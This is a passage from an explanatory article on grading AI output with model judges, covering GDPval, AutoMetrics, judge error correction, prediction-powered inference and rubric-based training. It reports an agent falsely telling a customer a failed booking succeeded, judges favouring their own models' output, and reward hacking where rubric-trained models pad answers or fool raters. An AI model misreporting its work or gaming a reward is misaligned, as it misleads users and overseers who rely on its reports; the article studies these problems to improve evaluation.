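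Expert review also makes the benchmark expensive, so OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare it with experts, the researchers recorded each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the grader and experts.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50% agreement, so the 5-point gap is more significant than it looks. Above that baseline, the grader scored 15.7 points to the experts' 20.8, or about three quarters as much. It also couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method.

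The grader and the experts agreed less often about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. Self-preference may not be the only cause, because strong work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and the experts also agreed less with one another about it. HealthBench has a similar weakness. The Decoder reported that at the benchmark's launch, GPT-4.1 gave its own answers higher scores than those of physicians.

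According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticised GDPval in November 2026. It objected that experts agreed only modestly with each other and that the prompts contain every detail a model needs, whereas finding out what matters is a large part of many jobs. OpenAI's own experiment supports the second objection, since GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average.

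SemiAnalysis released a rival test, GDPx, in which models have to search for the relevant facts themselves. One task involves a private equity deal with about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. These scores can't be compared directly with GDPval's, because GDPx measures how often a model completes a task and GDPval measures how often experts prefer its work.

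OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. That gain is OpenAI's own claim, and it doesn't show how often the model's work matches a professional's.

### Metrics built from about 80 examples

Many developers can't hire hundreds of experts and have only some thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't explain what users liked. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns such ratings into a metric. A language model first suggests criteria for the task, such as whether a product description mentions the reviews, and turns them into prompts for a model judge. The program adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48 existing ones, then scores the rated examples with both the judge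 prompts and the added metrics. Finally, it uses regression to weight the scores so that they best predict the human ratings, and keeps the five or so most useful metrics.

Physicians choose the criteria and points in HealthBench. In AutoMetrics, a model proposes the criteria and a regression sets the weights, so users influence the metric only through their ratings. AutoMetrics' improvement levelled off at about 80 rated examples in the three datasets large enough to test this. The table gives the Kendall correlation between automatic and human ratings for two judge models.

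| Task | Plain judge, Qwen3 32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3 32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel planning | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

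AutoMetrics was better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the differences are small. All the correlations are fairly low, so the method is more suitable for comparing averages over many outputs than for judging a single one. In the tenth comparison, on the travel dataset, it failed completely. That dataset had only 37 training examples, and a regression on so few can easily give weight to a metric that matched the ratings by luck. Ryan and colleagues advise people to read the chosen criteria and remove any that make no sense. They also found that metrics built with one judge model worked less well with another, so developers should rebuild them when they change models.

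### Credit for work an agent didn't do

When a model judge grades an agent from a transcript, a particularly serious mistake is to accept the agent's claim that it has completed a task, such as booking a flight, when the task failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied this mistake in simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can check the final state of the database. In one run, the booking system returned the message "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and a judge with a general rubric passed the run.

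The researchers showed a model the transcripts that the judge had marked wrongly, along with the true results, and had it rewrite the rubric. With the new rubric, the judge is supposed to look for evidence such as confirmed requests and tools that ran without errors. On 62 new transcripts, 52 of which were failures, the judge wrongly passed nine with the general rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often".

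The two judges disagreed on only those three transcripts. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the same one about a quarter of the time, so the result could easily be luck. Both judges also recognised only two of the ten successful runs. They used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do much better. In a second set of tasks, involving online shopping, the judges wrongly passed 22 and 23 of the 47 failures.

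### Correcting for a judge's errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the pass rate it reports. Let π be the true share of good outputs, s the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The judge then passes a share

q = sπ + f(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge passes 60% of all outputs, including 95% of good ones and 30% of bad ones. The share of outputs that are actually good is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

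The developer has to estimate s and f by having people label some outputs, and small errors in these estimates matter. If the judge really accepts 25% of bad outputs, the true pass rate is 50%, and if it accepts 35%, the rate is about 42%. The formula also multiplies any random error in q by 1/(s − f), which is about 1.5 here. The judge with the general rubric in the customer-service experiment barely distinguished good work from bad, with s at 20% and f at 17%. The factor would be about 37, which is too large for the formula to give a useful estimate.

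*NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark about a cancer of the nose and throat, compares a stronger judge with physicians. The judge matched 51.8% of the physicians' positive labels, 85.8% of their negative labels, and 70.5% of their labels overall. These figures imply that physicians labelled about 45% of the items positive and the judge only about 31%. The judge was too strict here, so the correction would raise its pass rate instead of lowering it. In another NPCBench sample, the same judge agreed with physicians 81.4% of the time, so its error rates on one set of answers may not apply to another.

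A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Suppose a second system writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 40% of its bad outputs and passes 62% of its outputs overall. It appears to beat the first system, which passed 60%, but its true pass rate is (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 40%, compared with 46% for the first. Correcting both systems with the same error rates would still rank the second one higher.

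### Combining machine grades with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly without estimating s and f. A model judge grades a large number of outputs, N, and people grade a random sample of n of them. The estimate is

(average machine grade over all N) + (average of human grade minus machine grade over the n).

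The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second measures the bias. Suppose the judge above passes 60% of 10,000 outputs. People grade 200 of them and pass 46%, while the judge passes 60% of the same 200. The correction is −14 points, so the estimated pass rate is 46%.

The human sample alone would also have given 46%, so the benefit is a more precise estimate. If the 200 outputs happen to be unusually good or bad, the human and judge pass rates will usually shift in the same direction, and the subtraction cancels part of that sampling error.

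This works well only if the judge usually agrees with people. A refined version therefore multiplies the machine grades in both terms by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is lower if the judge is less informative, so a useless judge has almost no influence. The table shows the standard error of each estimate with 200 human grades and 10,000 machine grades.

| Judge | Human grades only | Simple version | Weighted version |
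|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the worked example | 3.5 points | 2.9 points | 2.7 points |
| A judge with the error rates from *NPCBench* | 3.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |

With the better judge, 200 human grades are as informative as about 350 without it. With the weaker judge, the simple version of the method gives a worse estimate than the human grades alone, while the weighted version makes 200 grades as informative as about 240. Needing fewer grades is useful when a grade takes an expert 109 minutes, as in GDPval, but human grading is still necessary. The method also corrects the judge only towards what the raters would say. If the raters also prefer confident answers, the corrected estimate will contain the same bias.

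### Training against a rubric

Developers can also have a judge score answers against a rubric and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, even for tasks that have no tests or stored answers. But a model trained on the fever rubric might learn to add a long list of warning signs to every answer, even when they are irrelevant, because the list earns 8 points. The reward also wouldn't discourage errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

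Such training makes the earlier corrections unreliable, because the judge's error rates were measured on the old outputs. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, human raters accepted many more incorrect programs after the model's training.

Suppose the model judge in the example changes by a similar amount, so that it accepts 48% of bad outputs instead of 30%, while the true pass rate stays at 46%. The judge will now pass about 70% of outputs. A developer who still uses the old error rates will calculate (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 61%, and conclude that training improved the model by 15 points. Prediction-powered inference also overestimates the pass rate if the developer reuses the old human grades, because subtracting the old bias of 14 points from 70% gives 56%.

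A new random sample of human grades would show that the judge now overstates the pass rate by about 24 points, and the estimate would return to 46%. The developer therefore needs new human grades, which no number of machine grades can replace, after each substantial round of training.

Researchers who train models on rubrics usually try to test them on different criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a set of general health criteria that can serve as a training reward. Its developers tested the trained models on separate expert-written rubrics, including those from HealthBench. This guards against high scores from a model that has only learned to satisfy the training criteria. But GPT-4.1 applied the expert rubrics, so a model that had learned to write in a way that model judges rate highly could still score well.

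Ryan and colleagues used a more independent check when they applied AutoMetrics to an airline-booking agent. They built metrics from 25 tasks and let an optimiser rewrite the agent's instructions to raise its scores. On 25 other tasks, where a program checked whether the agent had succeeded, its success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising directly for the program's check raised it to 68%, which is not significantly different from 72%. So optimising for a learned metric can improve real performance as well as the metric's score. However, there were only 25 test tasks, and the optimiser changed only the agent's instructions over about 2,000 trial runs, which is much weaker optimisation pressure than training the model.

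For Japanese, people ranked the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT well below its automatic ranking. The system had been trained more heavily, partly against a model judge, but training against a judge was probably not the main cause of the gap, because the learned metrics overrated the system more than the organisers' model judges did.
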